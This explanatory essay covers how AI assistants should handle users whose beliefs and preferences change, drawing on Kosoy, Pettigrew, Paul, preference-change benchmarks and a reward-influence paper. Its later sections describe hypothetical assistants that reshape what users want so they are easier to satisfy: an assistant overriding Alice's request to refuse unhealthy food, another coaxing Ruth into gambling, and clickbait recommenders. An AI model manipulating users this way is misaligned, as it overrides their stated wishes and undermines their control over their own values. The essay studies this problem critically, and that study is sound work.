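Someone who updates by Bayes' theorem may expect to change her mind, but she can't expect her probability to rise or fall on average. If she thinks a report due on Wednesday is equally likely to raise her probability to 0.9 or lower it to 0.5, the average is 0.7, so her probability should already be 0.7. Without a report, it should stay there.

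The subjective regret bound requires a single prior from which all of Ruth's later beliefs follow by updating on evidence. No prior can produce a belief of 0.7 on Monday and 0.3 on Thursday if she saw no new evidence in between. Holding A is the best policy under her Monday beliefs, but holding B is best under her Thursday beliefs. "The best policy given what Ruth believes" therefore no longer picks out one policy, and regret can't be calculated without one to compare against.

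Inferring Ruth's preferences from her actions instead of her words wouldn't help. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers preferences this way, usually assumes that people act more or less optimally. If Ruth has held fund A for five years because she never noticed the fees, an AI using this method might infer that she doesn't much care about money.

Kosoy first proposed handling fickle users by having the AI believe later answers over earlier ones. This makes sense when people learn as they go, but it works badly for someone who changes her mind every few days, as the following example shows.

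Ruth has money in fund A and will withdraw it in two weeks. This week she believes that fund B will earn her $60 a week more than A. Next week she will believe the reverse, and she expects this change. Moving the money costs $50 each time. An AI that always acts on her latest beliefs will move the money to B now and back to A next week. If this week's beliefs are right, she gains $60 in the first week but pays $100 in charges, so she ends up $40 worse off than if the AI had done nothing.

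If she could count on keeping her current opinion, moving to B would gain her $120 for a single $50 charge. She can't, so her best choice this week is to leave the money in A, even though she thinks B is the better fund.

### One player for each moment

Much like the example, Kosoy's repair treats Ruth as a series of people who have to take one another into account. Economists already use this approach for people with dynamically inconsistent preferences, such as someone who always plans to start saving next month. Kosoy extends it to dynamically inconsistent beliefs.

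1. Take a history, meaning a full record of what the AI has done and observed up to some moment. Each possible history gets its own player, so "Ruth on Monday after the crash" and "Ruth on Thursday after the crash" are different players.
2. Each player chooses only the AI's next action at her own moment. She can't choose for the others.
3. The choices of all the players together make up the AI's policy.
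4. Each player judges that policy by her own values and by what the user believes at that moment.
5. The players are in equilibrium when none of them could do better by changing her own choice while the others keep theirs.

In the fund example, this week's Ruth leaves the money where it is because of what next week's Ruth would do. This is an equilibrium, and a sensible friend would advise the same.

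To measure how far an AI falls short of the equilibrium, Kosoy adds up Bellman errors. Named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, a Bellman error is the loss from a single step. Compare the value of making the best choice now with the value of the choice the AI in fact makes, and assume that everyone plays well afterwards in both cases. The difference is the error for that step. In symbols, if V(h) is the equilibrium value for the player at history h, and Q(h, a) is the value to her of taking action a now and leaving the rest to the later players, then

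Bellman error at h = V(h) − Q(h, a).

This week's Ruth gets 0 from leaving the money alone and −40 from moving it, so an AI that moves it makes an error of 40. Regret in the new sense is the sum of these errors over the histories that occur. If the AI plays the equilibrium throughout, every error is zero.

For a user who updates on the AI's observations by Bayes' theorem, the new measure, the sum of the errors, equals the old one, her subjective regret. Unlike the old measure, it also works for a user who doesn't update this way, because each step uses only the beliefs she holds at the time.

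A reader complained that the scheme had many parts and might benefit from a proof that it was the general answer to some formal question. Kosoy wasn't sure that alignment could be reduced to very simple assumptions. She thought most of the parts reflected assumptions about the user. For instance, the parts that deal with changing answers come from assuming that people have limited access to what they know and value. On that view, Ruth may have a fairly stable opinion about the two funds but be bad at reporting it, in which case the assistant should average her answers. If her opinion really does fluctuate, the assistant should plan around the fluctuations, but her answers alone may look the same in both cases.

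### Learning what one values

The players can differ in both their values and their beliefs, and each can be unsure about her own values. This lets Kosoy separate two kinds of change that are easy to confuse.

Suppose Ruth has never sailed and gives a probability of 0.2 to enjoying a boat enough to justify the price. Then she spends a week on a friend's boat, loves it, and raises the probability to 0.8. Kosoy counts this change as legitimate if Ruth learned something about values she already had, and as illegitimate if the week gave her a new taste, which would mean that her reward function itself changed. The equilibrium policy has an incentive to encourage legitimate changes and avoid illegitimate ones.

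This is a sensible way to treat beliefs. If an AI judges a trial sail by Ruth's present values, it has a reason to suggest one before she spends her savings, because she can expect to choose better afterwards. But "illegitimate" is a strong word for acquiring a new taste, and whether an assistant should try to prevent such changes is a question about preferences, not beliefs.

Ruth's answers also don't show whether she has discovered a taste or acquired one, because she says 0.2 before the trip and 0.8 after it in both cases. Kosoy's AI has to distinguish the two cases using Ruth's own beliefs about her values and how they change. Most people would find it hard to tell which had happened to them.

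### Decisions that can't be undone

An AI can believe the user's latest answer without lasting harm as long as it can still act on the next one. But if a decision is irreversible, the user's later answers can't change it.

In the original version of her scheme, Kosoy dealt with this through a commitment mechanism. The AI asks the user for a committed answer when it has to commit itself to something irreversible, and not much earlier. This timing gives her as much time to think as the situation allows, while still letting the AI act in time if something outside threatens her. The AI also describes the possible outcomes of each answer, leaving out any that are worse than another in every respect. She can take back even a committed answer. The AI can't then promise the best result overall, but it should make the best of whatever remains.

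Say that Ruth is considering an annuity, which would take a large part of her savings in return for an income for life. She can't cancel it. It will leave her $10,000 better off if her old employer's pension turns out to be small, and $10,000 worse off if the pension is generous. She gives a probability of 0.8 to the pension being small. In thousands of dollars, buying now is worth

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6.

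She could also wait a month, which costs 1 because the insurer's terms are getting worse. If the pension office will tell her the truth in that time, she will buy only if the annuity is good for her, so waiting is worth

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 − 1 = 7.

The assistant should wait, and ask her again when the letter comes.

Now suppose that no letter is coming. In a month Ruth will have a fresh opinion about the annuity but no new information, and she is as likely to be for it as against it, whatever the truth about the pension. If she is for it, she will buy, and the purchase will still be worth 6 because her new opinion is unrelated to the truth about the pension. If she is against it, she will get 0. After subtracting 1 for the delay, waiting is worth 0.5 × 6 − 1 = 2. Buying at once is worth 6, so the assistant should now do that.

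Most real cases lie between these two. If her later opinion is right with probability *a*, whatever the truth is, then waiting is worth 8*a* − 2(1 − *a*) − 1, or 10*a* − 3.

| What Ruth expects of her opinion in a month | Value of waiting | Value of buying now | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain to be right | 7 | 6 | Wait |
| Right nine times in ten | 6 | 6 | Either |
| No better than a coin flip | 2 | 6 | Buy now |
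| Certain to be against it, whatever the truth | −1 | 6 | Buy now |

Waiting is worthwhile only if the user's later view will be right more than nine times in ten. The threshold is this high because she is already fairly confident and the delay has a downside.

When the user's beliefs are dynamically inconsistent, Kosoy no longer needs a separate commitment mechanism, because the equilibrium already determines whether the AI should wait or commit. The AI decides based on the user's present beliefs about how good her future beliefs will be. Sometimes it can predict what she will come to believe, so she doesn't have to wait.

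The same feature offers some protection against deception. In one alternative design, the AI forecasts what its user would write after thinking about a problem for a long time, and acts on that. Kosoy worries that a hostile AI might exist in the forecast future and tamper with what the user writes there. If the user knows about that danger, an AI that works from her present beliefs will give the forecast answer less weight. Similarly, if Ruth knows that people over eighty lose a lot of money to telephone fraud, her assistant would be slower to act on a sudden change of mind at eighty-three. The feature doesn't protect a user who has never considered the danger.

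Ruth may also be wrong to think that a month will teach her nothing. If the assistant knows that a letter from the pension office is on its way, it should tell her, for the same reason that it told her about the fees. But if she underrates her judgement and the assistant has no particular fact to offer, relying on her present opinion of her future self will lead it to hurry her into irreversible decisions while scoring perfectly on Kosoy's measure.

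The measure also leaves out what she thinks afterwards. Suppose the assistant buys the annuity when buying is worth 6 and waiting is worth 2. A month later Ruth gives a probability of only 0.3 to the pension being small, which makes the purchase worth −4 by her new beliefs. She may be furious, but she has nothing left to choose, so the regret is zero. If the assistant had waited, it would have made an error of 4 by her earlier beliefs, and if it had then bought the annuity against her later judgement, it would have made a second error of 4. Ignoring her later opinion of the purchase seems right if that opinion is a passing mood, but less so if she has become wiser in a way she didn't expect.

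All this assumes that the AI can tell which actions are irreversible. Shah thought it would be easy to get a well-motivated AI to see that it should help people understand their values and avoid irreversible, high-impact actions until they do. Dai asked how the AI could know which actions were irreversible without already knowing those values. No action can be reversed with all its consequences. When people call an action reversible, they mean that they can undo the part that matters to them, so what counts as reversible depends on their values. An AI that is slightly unsure of someone's values can avoid whatever would be irreversible under any of the likely ones. If it is very unsure, almost everything it might do will be irreversible under at least one of them.

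This objection has little force for an annuity, because the contract is obviously permanent. It applies better to selling the shares that Ruth's father left her. She could buy the same number back the next day, so an assistant that treats shares as money would classify the sale as reversible, but Ruth might disagree.

### When the AI can't represent what she believes

Shah later gave another reason to expect intent alignment to cover much of this. He compared it with assistance games, mathematical models in which an AI helps a person whose goals it doesn't know. The AI keeps a range of hypotheses about those goals and gathers information about them so that it can help better. Shah expected that an AI trying to help its user would do the same, and hoped that it could do so without the models' stricter assumptions, such as that the person's goals never change.

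That is plausible for most of what Ruth needs. A well-meaning assistant that knows about money will mention the fees, ask again before it signs the annuity, and take a pension statement more seriously than a change of mood, all without needing a theorem. But good intentions aren't enough for it to know how far to trust a given change of mind, and the right decision in the annuity example depends on that.

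Kosoy's bound fills this gap only under realizability, the assumption that the hypotheses the AI can represent include the truth, which here means the user's real beliefs. Kosoy thinks her criterion looks correct if the AI's prior allows an accurate model of those beliefs. She says the bound guarantees nothing if the beliefs are too complicated for that. She was especially worried about an AI powerful enough to cause a catastrophe but not to know that it shouldn't, and she proposed a second condition to cover that case, a bound on what she calls dangerousness.

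A failure of realizability needn't look strange from outside. Suppose every hypothesis the assistant can consider describes a Ruth who updates by Bayes' theorem. She changes her mind about the annuity for no reason. The assistant can't represent a change without a reason, so it concludes that she has learned something it didn't see, perhaps from a friend. After a few such changes, it believes that her opinions in a month's time tend to be very well informed, and sets *a* to 0.95. It then estimates that waiting is worth 6.5, so it waits. If her changes of mind are coin flips, waiting is worth only 2, which leaves her 4 worse off by her own reckoning. Although the assistant is trying to do what she wants throughout, more observation makes its mistake worse, because it treats each new whim as evidence of more private information.

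Designers could add hypotheses in which the user is fickle, and this might be enough for Ruth's moods. It isn't a general solution, because people change their minds in ways that nobody has thought to list. By 2023 Kosoy was working on a different protocol for learning and acting on a user's values. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), an overview of her research programme, calls it Physicalist Superimitation and describes it as hypothesized.

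Another approach is to allow incomplete hypotheses. In a paper on robust decision-making, Diffractor (a pseudonym) and Kosoy worked with models that give a set of probability distributions for each decision, where an ordinary model gives one. Such a model can be true without being complete. For example, the assistant might know only that Ruth's later opinion will be right between 50% and 95% of the time, and that can be true even if no detailed theory of Ruth is. Kosoy had already warned in describing the dialogic scheme that capturing some properties of a user's beliefs in this way might not be good enough.

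In the annuity example, that range makes waiting worth anything from 2 to 6.5, while buying now is worth 6. An assistant that prepares for the worst case will compare 2 with 6 and sign the contract today.

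## When the user's preferences change

When Ruth was wrong about the fees, her assistant could correct her by showing her the fee schedule. It has no similar fix when she stops saving for her nephews and wants a boat instead. Neither wish is a mistake, so more information won't settle which one the assistant should act on.

Most changes in people's preferences have nothing to do with AI. People grow old, have children, or slowly take on the outlook of the people they work with. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) gives an example. Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests she makes for unhealthy food. Later she asks for some. The assistant can respect what she wanted earlier or what she wants now, and aiming to do what Alice wants doesn't determine which it should choose.

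### Serving one Ruth at a time

The simplest policy is to serve only the user's present preferences. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2018) describes Erik, whose pension scheme offers him a free trip to a white-knuckle theme park when he is ninety if he pays an extra £50 this month. Erik would love the trip now but probably won't at ninety. An assistant that consults only his present tastes will pay the £50.

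A defender of this policy could reply that Erik presumably cares today about what he will enjoy at ninety, so his present wishes, taken together, already rule out the offer. That is true of many people. But on this view, the older Erik's interests count only as much as the younger Erik cares about them, and regret is easiest to foresee in people who care least about their old age.

Suppose instead that the assistant does whatever Ruth will later be glad it did. Pettigrew shows why this fails with a choice between a spy thriller and a romantic novel. The reader knows that whichever book she chooses, she will get caught up in it and be glad she chose it. Her later gladness therefore gives no reason to pick the romance, even though her strong present preference for it does. An assistant that looks only at later approval might also overrule Ruth, a competent adult, and refuse to buy the boat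 because it confidently predicts that she will thank it at seventy-five.

Her thanks might not even be good evidence. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, discusses a similar problem with governments that "nudge" people towards certain choices. One test of a nudge is whether people approve of it by their own standards. If the choice changes their values, they may approve afterwards only because their values have changed. (An AI that can change a user's values itself has an even easier way to earn her approval.)

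Holding Ruth to her past wishes is even worse, because she could then never buy the boat. As a small boy, the philosopher Richard Hare wanted to be an engine driver. He later asked whether that wish should count for anything if someone offered him the job just as he was about to start a doctorate in Greek literature. But an assistant that always follows the latest wish can't help Alice resist the later requests she expected to make, as she asked it to.

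Alice may really have changed, though it would be more convenient if she were just tempted. Economists often treat temptation as a brief change in preferences, but Pettigrew thinks a tempted person's values stay the same while something else, such as fear or a craving, drives what she does. She feels pulled in two directions, which she wouldn't if her values had simply switched. He compares two people who ask for a priest on their deathbeds. Bill, a lifelong atheist who has always valued facing death without religion, asks out of terror. Brenda converted days earlier, after standing repeatedly in front of Michelangelo's *Pietà*. Pettigrew thinks Bill would be acting against his current values, while Brenda has really changed.

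If he is right, an assistant that delays Ruth's panicked order to sell everything in a crash is serving what she values now, not holding her to her past. But this reasoning is dangerous, because the assistant can dismiss any change it didn't expect as a temptation. Bill and Brenda make the same request, and the assistant can tell them apart only by their histories. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) similarly argues that some shifts in people's moral judgments reflect a better-formed view while others may deserve to be ignored, so an AI's designers have to understand what is causing them.

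### Weighing the selves against each other

Pettigrew's own answer is to count all of them. He treats a person as something like a company whose members are her selves at different times. The present self is its chief executive, and makes decisions for the whole company until the next self takes over. To choose between options, she should:

1. Use her present beliefs to judge how likely each outcome is.
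2. Find the utility that each of her selves, past, present and future, gives to each outcome.
3. Combine those utilities in a weighted average, with weights that add up to 1.
4. Choose the option whose average is highest once she has allowed for the probabilities.

The first step uses only Ruth's present beliefs because they normally already include whatever she learned earlier. Pettigrew doesn't think the same is true of values. When Ruth lost interest in leaving money to her nephews, she didn't form her new values by treating the old ones as evidence.

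Suppose that at sixty-two she has two plans for retirement. In the risky plan she sells her flat, buys the boat and puts the rest of her money in shares. In the safe plan she keeps the flat and charters a boat for two weeks a year. The scores below already allow for the ways each plan might turn out.

| Plan | Ruth at sixty-two | Ruth at seventy-five |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | 10 | 2 |
| Safe | 4 | 9 |

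Let *w* be the weight of her present self, so that her later self gets 1 − *w*. The plans are then worth

risky: 10*w* + 2(1 − *w*) = 2 + 8*w*

safe: 4*w* + 9(1 − *w*) = 9 − 5*w*

The risky plan wins only if 2 + 8*w* is greater than 9 − 5*w*, so *w* must exceed 7/13, or about 0.54. With equal weights, the safe plan wins by 6.5 to 6. If her present self gets a weight of 0.6, the risky plan wins by 6.8 to 6.

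Each later score is the one Ruth would give after living through that plan. It doesn't matter whether she would then wish she had chosen the other plan. Pettigrew illustrates this with two menus. With the first, you take a pill that makes you love lemon sorbet, and love chocolate ice cream even more, and then you eat the sorbet. With the second, you take a pill that makes you hate both, but the ice cream slightly less, and then you eat the ice cream. Either way you will prefer ice cream to sorbet, but you should take the first menu because you will love what you eat. So an assistant that tries to spare Ruth regret should consider how good her life will be by her later values, not just whether she will want to swap.

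The method also needs both Ruths to use the same scale. Pettigrew compares the problem to averaging temperatures when some are in Celsius and others in Fahrenheit. If one point on the older Ruth's scale is worth two on the younger one's, the older Ruth's scores become 4 and 18, and the risky plan wins only if *w* is above 0.7. Getting the scale wrong can therefore be as harmful as getting the weight wrong. The result can also depend on how finely Ruth describes the outcomes. Pettigrew proposes describing them in enough detail to include everything that any of her selves will ever care about, which would be hard for Ruth or her assistant to do.

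### Who sets the weight?

Pettigrew thinks rationality places few limits on the weights. He offers considerations to help people set them. Most of these develop the philosopher Derek Parfit's idea that we should care more about the selves we are more closely connected to. The connection might be shared memories and beliefs, or shared values.

Pettigrew also appeals to sacrifice. He imagines Roshni, whose late grandmother gave up a great deal for Roshni's education and wanted her to go to university. He thinks Roshni may reasonably take that wish into account, and he argues that people who have justly benefited from certain sacrifices are obliged to give some weight to the wishes of those who made them. He applies the same principle to a person's past selves. Ruth can afford a boat at sixty-two because she lived cheaply for seventeen years for her nephews' sake, so her younger self has some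 claim on the money.

Giving even a small weight to a user's past preferences can change which plan wins. Suppose the younger Ruth would score the risky plan 1 and the safe plan 8. If a tenth of the total weight moves from Ruth's present self to her younger self, the weights become 0.5 for the present, 0.4 for the future and 0.1 for the past. The safe plan now wins by 6.4 to 5.9.

If the weights depend on shared values, Ruth's later self counts for less the more she changes, even though a big change makes later regret likely. Pettigrew also lets the weights differ between options. If the risky plan would change Ruth so much that her later self got a weight of only 0.3, while the safe plan left it at 0.5, the risky plan would win by 7.6 to 6.5. So a plan could score better because it would turn her into someone she would hardly recognize. Ruth might accept that when deciding for herself, but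 an assistant shouldn't assume that she does.

*Choosing for Changing Selves* (Open for Debate, 2021), Pettigrew's short restatement of the view, does not specify the exact weights. He thinks the present self owes something to future selves because her decisions affect them, though perhaps she may favour herself a little.

An intent-aligned AI can fill the gap by asking Ruth how much her future selves should count. This is much better than choosing a weight for her, and it is usually enough for decisions she can reverse. If she says 0.6, the assistant buys the boat, and she can sell it later at some loss.

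The trouble is that her answer to this question can change too. At seventy-five she may say that her younger self deserved only 0.4, which would have favoured the safe plan. If the assistant can foresee this, it might average the two answers, but then it needs weights for the answers. Suppose it uses her first answer for that as well, giving 0.6 to what she says at sixty-two and 0.4 to what she will say at seventy-five. The present self's weight becomes

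0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52,

which is below 7/13. The safe plan wins, although her first answer, applied directly, favoured the risky one. Asking her how to combine the answers doesn't help, because whoever replies will again be Ruth at a particular age.

The assistant has to treat some answer as final, and the present Ruth's is usually the sensible choice, because she is the only one it can ask and the money is hers. But this is a rule about whose intent counts, and the assistant can't derive it from her present intent without already assuming the rule. The rule is also least satisfactory when the decision is permanent, because the present Ruth is then settling a dispute to which she is a party. The same problem arises with Alice, whose answer about how the assistant should treat her later self may well be different when she is hungry than on the day she makes her request.

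### What she can't know beforehand

Ruth could calculate the weighted average only because she had scores for her later self. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that people facing some of life's biggest choices can't get such scores. Her main example, in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (2015), is having a first child.

Paul builds on a thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Mary knows all the physics of colour, but she doesn't know what it is like to see red until she leaves the room, so she can't know beforehand whether seeing it will delight or frighten her. Paul calls an experience *epistemically transformative* if it teaches you something that you could learn only by having it. It is *personally transformative* if it changes what it is like to be you, perhaps by replacing your core preferences. Having a child is transformative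 in both ways for most people.

She argues that prospective parents usually choose by imagining what having a child would be like for them. If they can't know what it would be like, they can't assign it even an approximate value, so choosing on this basis isn't rational, whether or not they decide to have a child. She isn't claiming that people shouldn't have children, or that they couldn't choose rationally on other grounds.

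This kind of ignorance can matter more than the choice of weights. In the retirement example, the risky plan won only if her present preferences had a weight above 0.54, because her later self scored it only 2. If her later self scored it 9 or more, it would win with any positive weight on the present.

Several philosophers think Paul exaggerates how little we can know. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015) argue in *Expecting the Unexpected* that people can estimate the value of epistemically transformative experiences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes other objections. Elizabeth Harman suggests that raising a much younger sibling gives someone evidence about parenthood. Paul replies that someone who has learned enough that way has already been through the transformation. Amy Kind thinks that a person with a good enough imagination could build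 on the experience of babysitting to imagine being a parent.

Sarah Moss's argument is the most relevant one for an AI, and it supports Paul. If half of mothers call childbirth miraculous, a woman might conclude that she has an even chance of feeling the same. But perhaps only a tenth of those who decline an epidural say this, and she may not know which group she belongs to. If Ruth were thinking of adopting a child, her assistant could draw on far more parents' accounts than she could read, but it might not be able to identify which facts about her make her an exception. Still, knowing how often people in roughly her position regretted adopting would be better than nothing, and Ruth could reasonably use that rate as a rough score.

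Chang's *Transformative Choices* distinguishes choices that lead to a transformative event from choices where the act of choosing itself transforms you. Chang argues that the first kind raises no special difficulty for standard accounts of rational choice. If adopting is the second kind for Ruth, part of what the assistant would need to know doesn't exist until she has chosen, so no forecast can supply it. The assistant should give her the facts and leave the decision to her, however well it can predict what she will do.

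### Dropping preferences as the target

Some researchers conclude that an AI shouldn't aim to satisfy preferences at all. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object that most alignment methods treat a person's preferences as fixed. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, developers train a model to produce answers that people rate highly, using an estimate of what those people prefer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think fixed preferences are a reasonable assumption over short periods, but not for an assistant that helps someone for years.

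One fix is for the AI to aim for what the user would prefer if she were better informed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this works when she changes her mind because she has learned something, but not when her values drift, when she deliberately cultivates new ones, or when an experience transforms her. In those cases, her new preferences are no better informed than the old ones. They also doubt that combining the preferences of a person's selves at different times solves the problem, since someone must still decide how much weight each self gets, and a person has a practical unity that a collection of momentary selves lacks. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) similarly warns that an AI aligned to someone's preferences at one moment may misrepresent her longer-term commitments.

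They propose instead that a general-purpose assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant is unsure what its user prefers and doesn't pretend to know the best answer to a hard choice. It lets her values change through exploration, reflection or even drift, without manipulating or restricting them. They suggest training AI systems on people's judgments about how an assistant ought to behave. The system would still learn Ruth's preferences, but its standard for how to help her would come from those judgments.

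This gives sensible guidance about the boat. The assistant would explain how the purchase might leave her worse off at seventy-five, mention the nephews, and let her decide. The guidance is less helpful for Alice, because respecting her autonomy may conflict with respecting her underlying values when she asks for the food.

Accepting the proposal also means accepting that intent doesn't settle the question, since the standard doesn't come from the user. A defender of intent alignment could answer that Ruth wants a good assistant, so her intent includes the standard. Perhaps it does, but she may want a stricter assistant at seventy-five than she did at sixty-two, and the assistant would still need a way to choose between her earlier and later preferences.

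### Whether current models notice a change

An assistant must notice that Ruth's old and new wishes differ before it can weigh them against each other. Benchmarks of language models with long histories or added memory test this simpler ability. PrefEval (2025), an early one, covers long conversations but keeps the user's preferences fixed.

PersonaMem, a benchmark also from 2025, includes preferences that change. It spreads information about a user over as many as 60 sessions, mixed with unrelated topics. According to *Beyond Memory Construction* (2026), some questions test whether a model can follow how a preference changes over time, and others test whether it can apply what it knows about the user in a new situation. *RGMem* (2025) reports that a plain language model scored 51.86% across the benchmark, and that adding RGMem's own memory system raised the score by more than 22 points. That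 is a big gain, but the result comes from the system's developers, and the overall score covers much more than changed preferences.

A wrong answer on such a benchmark could mean that the model forgot what the user said, or that it remembered but failed to update. Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these errors in *HorizonBench*. They generated six months of conversations for each of 360 simulated users. In one case, a user who likes Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and starts to prefer direct advice. She mentions the new job but doesn't say that her preference has changed. The model later has to pick the reply that suits her best from five options. When a preference has changed, one of the wrong replies usually fits the old preference.

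The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, chose correctly 52.8% of the time, and ten models did worse than the 20% expected from guessing. The scores are low partly because Li and colleagues kept only the 4,245 questions that five models had answered wrongly without the history. All 25 models did worse on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, but only by 2.7 percentage points on average. When the models were wrong, they chose the outdated reply 29.2% of the time, compared with 25% if errors had been spread evenly. These averages show a consistent but fairly small failure to update.

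A smaller experiment gives stronger evidence. On 200 questions, the researchers varied what OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon could read.

| What the model reads | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| The full history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Only the relevant conversations | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| The relevant conversations and one sentence stating the change | 49.0% | 69.0% |

Removing all the irrelevant material didn't help, so the models weren't just losing track of facts in a long history. They often didn't work out what a life event meant for the user, even when it was in front of them. Memory tools didn't help either. When a search tool picked ten passages for Claude Opus 4.5 to read, the model's accuracy on changed preferences fell from 52.1% to between 40% and 43%. Search can miss the relevant conversation because one about a promotion, for example, doesn't look related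 to a question about how someone likes to discuss philosophy.

But a real assistant shouldn't draw such conclusions too quickly. Li and colleagues also followed 160 people for 13 weeks, who rated their preferences before and after events they had planned. Only 17.5% of the events were followed by large shifts in two or more of the six preferences that people had thought might be affected. If Ruth's assistant assumed that every new job or house move had changed her tastes, it would usually be wrong. Unlike the models in the test, which had to choose a reply without asking the user anything, Ruth's assistant can ask her, and her answer would supply the one sentence that helped both models.

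## When the AI itself changes what the user wants

When Ruth stopped saving for her nephews and wanted a boat, her assistant only had to respond to the change. But an assistant that talks to her for thirty years will also affect her preferences. It can therefore satisfy her either by giving her more of what she wants or by getting her to want things that are easier to provide.

Developers who reward an AI for satisfying its users also reward it for changing what users want, if the change makes them easier to satisfy. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* continues the story of Alice, who asked her assistant to refuse her future requests for unhealthy food. Suppose the assistant's developers trained it to maximize her future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfied her more than urging her to eat well. It then ignores her original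 request and supports her fast-food habit. Alice ends up truly satisfied, though she might have been horrified by this outcome when she made the request.

When an assistant changes what a user wants, it becomes harder to weigh the user's present self against their future self, because the assistant helps determine who that future self will be.

### Ten days by the sea

Suppose Ruth takes a ten-day holiday and lets her assistant plan each day. She loves sailing, but the wind is unreliable, so she rates an average day of sailing 5 out of 10. Ten days of sailing would total 50 points.

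The town also has a casino, which doesn't depend on the wind. Ruth has no interest in gambling and would give a day there 1 point. But the assistant predicts that if it spends the first day coaxing her to play the slot machines with free credit, she will come to enjoy them. She would then give the first day 0 points and each of the nine later days 9, for a total of 81. By her old tastes, the same ten days are worth 9 points.

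If the assistant planned nothing, Ruth would stay at the hotel with a book, which both versions of her would rate at 3 points a day. The Ruth who loves slot machines would find sailing dull and rate it at only 2.

| Plan for the ten days | Total by her old tastes | Total by her new tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Sailing | 50 | 20 |
| Casino | 9 | 81 |
| Hotel | 30 | 30 |

An assistant that maximizes her daily scores will choose the casino. It doesn't need to lie to her, and afterwards she will sincerely tell her friends she had a wonderful time.

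### A model with more than one reward function

Researchers usually describe a problem like this as a Markov decision process, which consists of the possible states of the world, the actions an AI can take, the chances of moving from one state to another, and a reward function that scores each step. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* extends this to a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, or DR-MDP, with five parts:

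- *S* is the set of states the outside world can be in, such as windy or calm.
- Θ is the set of "cognitive states" the user can be in. Each one, written θ, includes whatever affects how she scores things, so it covers beliefs and moods as well as tastes.
- *A* is the set of actions open to the AI.
- *T*(*s*′, θ′ | *s*, θ, *a*) is the probability that the world moves to *s*′ and the user to θ′ if the AI takes action *a* when they are in *s* and θ.
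- *R*<sub>θ</sub>(*s*, *a*, *s*′) is the score that the user would give to a step when her cognitive state is θ. There is one such function for every θ.

The fourth part lets the AI's actions change the user. The fifth lets one day have several scores, since a day at the casino can be judged by the tastes Ruth has then, the tastes she had before, or tastes she never acquires. The model doesn't specify which score counts. The paper calls a problem "normatively ambiguous" when no plan is best by every reward function the user could come to have, and Ruth's holiday is one such problem.

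According to the paper, a single reward function isn't enough, even if Ruth's tastes are treated as part of the state of the world. Such a function either scores each day by the tastes she has that day, which is only one of several options, or leaves open which tastes to use.

In the model, an AI influences Ruth if her cognitive states develop differently, or with different probabilities, than they would if the AI did nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal plan for that objective influences her.

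### Eight ways to keep score

The paper compares eight objectives. The table applies them to the holiday, assuming that the assistant considers only the three plans and that Ruth's tastes would not have changed on their own.

| Objective | Tastes used to score each day | Choice for Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those she has on that day | Casino, 81 to 50 |
| Final reward | Those she has at the end | Casino, 81 to 50 |
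| Initial reward | Those she has at the start | Sailing, 50 to 9 |
| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had without the AI | Sailing, 50 to 9 |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those she has on that day, but the AI may not alter how they develop | Sailing, because the casino plan is forbidden |
| Myopic reward | Those she has now, ignoring all later days | Sailing, 5 to 0 on the first day |
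| Privileged reward | Those the designers consider correct | Sailing or casino, depending on the designers |
| ParetoUD | Every set she could come to have | Hotel |

Real-time and final reward give the AI the most freedom to change its user, and both resemble methods already in use. A recommender system trained to maximize clicks over time scores each recommendation by the tastes the user has when she sees it. People rate a chatbot's answers after reading them, so an answer may already have influenced the person judging it.

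Judging by initial tastes keeps Ruth out of the casino, but if she had arrived as a keen gambler and begun to tire of gambling, it would have given the assistant a reason to draw her back in. The paper calls this "reward lock-in". Judging by initial tastes can also push people away from those tastes. In an example adapted from Derek Parfit, a man called Derek dreams of becoming a poet, though he would hate the life. An AI that judges by his initial ambition gets him to become a poet and keeps him at it, however miserable he is.

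Natural shifts reward allows for the ways people change on their own, but it gives the AI no reason to help them improve on those changes. It also gets Derek's case wrong in the same way. Privileged reward works if the designers choose the right tastes, so they still face the original problem.

Myopic reward can still be unsafe, because some influence raises reward immediately. In the paper's example, clickbait gets the most engagement today but leaves users disillusioned with the service, so an AI that plans one step ahead always shows it. An AI that plans further ahead can account for that disillusionment, and avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. But a longer horizon makes things worse on Ruth's holiday. Over *H* days, sailing yields a reward of 5*H* and the casino plan 9(*H* − 1), so the casino plan gives more reward on any holiday of three days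 or more. The paper proves a general version for simple cases with two possible reward functions. If the average reward after a permanent change is higher than the best average without it, an AI that maximizes real-time reward will make the change whenever its horizon is long enough.

The two remaining objectives are too cautious. Constrained real-time reward works for the holiday because sailing doesn't change Ruth's tastes, but in most of the paper's examples it permits only doing nothing. ParetoUD requires a plan to be at least as good as doing nothing by every set of tastes the user could come to have. It then rules out any plan that another passing plan beats by one set of tastes without doing worse by any other. Doing nothing, which here means staying at the hotel, scores 30 by both Ruth's old tastes and the gambler's tastes she could acquire, so the casino fails with 9 by the old tastes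 and sailing fails with 20 by the new ones. ParetoUD therefore keeps Ruth at the hotel for all ten days, rejecting sailing because of tastes she need never acquire.

### The same numbers with opera

In another version of the example, an opera festival replaces the casino. Ruth finds opera tedious and would give a performance 1 point. The assistant could spend the first day teaching her to follow the music. She would give that day 0 points, but would then give each of the nine performances 9. By her old tastes, the opera is worth 9 points in total and sailing is worth 50, the same as in the casino version.

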